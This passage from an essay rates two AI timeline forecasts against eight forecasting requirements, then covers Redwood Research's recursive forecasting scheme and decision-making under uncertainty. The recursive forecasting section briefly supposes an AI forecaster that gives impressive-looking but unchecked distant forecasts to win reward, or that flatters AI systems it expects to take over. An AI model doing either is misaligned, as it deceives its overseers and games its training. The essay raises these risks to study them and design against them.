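Not every forecaster needs all eight. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's study had no trend to extend, but they understood what a country needs to build a bomb. A tested explanation like theirs can make up for a short or missing data series. But nothing makes up for an unclear target. Redwood Research gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction at all (powerful AI by early 2027), but wished the company had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen along the way.

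### Two confident claims

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In October 2025, Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* put the chance of general AI within seven years at well under 0.1%, lower than the chance that Jill Stein of the Green Party wins the 2028 presidential election.

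| Requirement | AI research automated in 2027 | No general AI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise target event | Partly met | Partly met |
| Long series | Barely met | Not met |
| Hindcasts | Not met | Not met |
| Rival curves | Partly met | Not met |
| Link from measure to event | Partly met | Partly met |
| Explanation | Partly met | Partly met |
| Surprises | Partly met | Not met |
| Near-term markers | Met | Partly met |

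### AI research automated in 2027

Lifland and his co-authors count a company as having a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The idea is clear, but no company will ever face that choice, and only insiders could say what their company would choose. Critics and supporters may also disagree later about whether the condition about a slowdown held, because Anthropic has already delayed a training run by six weeks.

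Their strongest evidence is that several methods give similar dates.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can sustain itself | 2027 |
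| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on the same year or so of data from one or two companies, and none of the curves levels off. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If 1.4 is right and the pace stays constant, a forecast of September 2027 moves to the end of that year. At 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, it moves to about April 2028.

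The data may also show a one-time jump instead of a faster pace. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test them. The faster pace has lasted about a year, which is long enough to support a forecast for mid-2027 but slightly too short for one that reaches December.

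The claim does worst on hindcasts. In August, even the group's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance to what METR later found. The group then kept only the runs of its model that matched the finding. That is the correct procedure if the model is sound, but such a large surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Someone who had been 90% sure of the model, and had thought the acceleration 30% likely if the model was wrong, should now be at most 55% sure of it. To their credit, Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model failed and say they reached no strong conclusions.

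In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's finding that models could not design a useful test of AI is evidence against this. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but the company could check now whether they have reached that level.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which task horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers, estimate how fast that speedup doubles, and extrapolate to the speedup they expect from an automated coder. This measure is more closely tied to the event being forecast than task horizon is, but it relies heavily on staff self-reports.

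Task horizons would have been a poor guide in any case. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. The same models' horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the work, equivalent to about two years of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The writer had expected horizons on the easily checked tasks to be only four times as long as on METR's.

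The group explains continued acceleration by saying that AI improves AI research, but the strength of this feedback is still poorly measured. Its forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns, the most visible kind of surprise in 2026. Other surprises are possible too. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter published on 30 November that AI could greatly speed up AI development in 2027, but that it doesn't know when or by how much. The institute names three things that might slow progress: too little computing power, too little new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results on its own.

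Markers are easy to find with such a short lead time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, promised the company's analysis of its pace within weeks. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance and names a result that should appear by spring with 80% probability if AI is on course for the event, but only 30% if it isn't. The forecast should rise to 80% if the result appears and fall to 30% if it doesn't. The group publishes regular updates, so readers can watch it make such revisions.

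All this justifies a substantial probability for 2027, but Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% is at least as defensible as the group's "likely". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built anything close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

### No general AI by 2032

Bouchard defines general AI as a system that at least matches people in four respects: how few examples it needs to learn something, how reliably it works, how well it handles new problems, and how creative it is. The first two can be measured, but people will disagree about the other two. This definition is much stricter than Lifland's. An AI that took over AI research would not meet it if it needed far more examples than a person does, so both forecasts could come true. But Bouchard says that only a system that meets this definition could plausibly automate all human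 labour.

The essay's best argument is about measurement. Like Witkin, Bouchard objects that most benchmarks have to be gradable by software, and adds that developers have little reason to publish tests on which every model scores zero. OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks later supported the first point. But if test scores are a poor guide to general ability, they are also a poor guide to when AI will reach it. That is a reason to give a wider range of dates, whereas a probability of 0.1% implies extreme confidence.

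Bouchard also argues that progress should stall because language models mostly memorise, the gains from making them larger are shrinking, and there is no huge store of examples of people using computers to train them on, as there was for text. Bouchard therefore predicted that AI would not rapidly improve at tasks that require it to act on a computer. METR's tasks are of this kind, and the horizon on them then rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to about 16 hours by the following spring. Bouchard also cited a METR study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but METR has since found signs of a large speedup at Anthropic. The explanation may still be right about the long run, although the first prediction Bouchard drew from it was wrong.

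For hindcasts, the essay lists other people's forecasts that came true late or not at all. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021, and Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by September 2025. These failures show that some fast forecasts were wrong, but not that Bouchard's reasoning gives good probabilities. To rule out a true rate of 1% for claims that someone rates at 0.1%, a reader would need to see about 300 comparable claims, none of which came true.

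In the comments, Steven Byrnes offered something close to a hindcast. Bouchard had accepted that a new method might one day replace language models, but thought it extremely unlikely that one would go from first idea to general AI in seven years. Byrnes replied that in 2018 the methods behind today's language models were little more than a paper or two, and that anyone told what they would do by 2025 would have called it absurd. He recommended wider error bars. Bouchard answered that language models still aren't general AI after seven years, and that even people who expect them to become general AI usually allow another two to seven years, for a total of nine to 14. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but one case can't show that the chance of a faster path is below one in a thousand.

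The essay names a new method as a possible surprise and says there is "no telling how long it will take to be discovered", which is hard to reconcile with so low a probability. Bouchard also reports being a little over 95% confident in the estimate. If the remaining doubt is close to 5%, and the probability in that case is the 9% from Lindy's rule, the doubt alone contributes about 0.45%, several times the claimed maximum. The essay also says that about three quarters of AI experts don't think larger language models will lead to general AI. If the others have a 2% chance of being right, and there is a 10% chance of success by 2032 if they are, the result is 0.2%, which is also above the claimed maximum.

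Bouchard suggests tests that language models should fail, including beating the stock market, playing a newly released video game, and making a novel scientific discovery or theoretical advance. These tests are useful, but Bouchard doesn't say how much a success would change the forecast. The last has arguably been passed, since Scott Alexander lists a low forecast for AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 as one of forecasters' failures. Someone who agreed with every criticism in Bouchard's essay could reasonably expect general AI to come late, and might put the chance for 2032 at a few percent.

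### A chain of short forecasts

Long-range forecasts would be easier to trust if people could check them sooner. *Recursive forecasting* describes a way to do this for AI forecasters, designed by Arun and colleagues at Redwood Research. An AI trained on quickly graded answers may have learned to make distant forecasts that look impressive, because nobody could check them in time to reward accuracy. So the developer asks the AI to predict its own next forecast.

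To forecast a November election, the AI predicts in August what its September forecast will be, and so on until the election. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and only the last is scored against the election result. If the AI could foresee a mistake in its later forecasts, it would have a reason to avoid that mistake when it made them, so its best strategy at every step is to try to predict the actual result.

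People could also predict their own future forecasts. If Lifland had predicted in August that his median would stay the same, he would have been off by about three years in November. Readers would learn, long before the event, how stable the forecasts are.

However, a chain of forecasts can't supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks. A ten-year chain of quarterly forecasts has forty steps. If each revision typically moves the median by six months, and the revisions are independent, the median will typically end up more than three years from where it started. A shared bias accumulates faster. If every forecaster expects the next forecast to be one month earlier than the evidence supports, the forty steps also add up to more than three years. Arun expects training to correct such biases, because each one produces an error that can be penalised. But without a true result at the end of the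 chain, the forecasts could agree perfectly with one another and still carry no information about the outcome.

The true result may also be unavailable or spoiled. An AI forecasting whether AI systems will take over might expect those systems to control its rewards after a takeover, and so give the answer it thinks would please them. A forecast can also cause what it predicts. In Arun's example, several companies ask an AI whether their rivals will stay cautious. The AI predicts that the rivals will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true. Forecasts of when AI milestones will arrive carry this risk whatever form they take, since the companies building AI read them.

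### Acting without confidence

A forecast can fail most of the eight requirements and still be useful. Ord compares AI to a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor of the town below can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Evacuation plans are worth making if they cost less than a fifth of the loss they would prevent. If the 20% came from a poor model and the true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the plans are still worth making when that loss is more than 20 times their cost.

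This reasoning works best for precautions that impose little burden or are useful anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates, and oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they impose large and uneven burdens. The reader who replied to them asked that policies also help if the risk turns out to be high, which would rule out some measures that impose little burden but are weak. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

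Broad forecasts can also justify slow projects. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The book would then keep about 80% of its value, so he thinks it is still worth writing. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

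*Enough about AI timelines* goes further and says that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong plan. This is true of some plans, but money and careers often can't be divided between early and late arrival. Suppose one project is worth 10 if AI research is automated by the end of 2028 and 1 if it isn't, while a second is worth 2 and 4 in the same two cases. The first is better if the chance of automation by then is above 27%. Someone who puts that chance at 45% and someone who puts it at 60% should both choose the first project, so they gain nothing by settling their disagreement. Someone at 15% should choose the second, so their disagreement with the other two would be worth settling.
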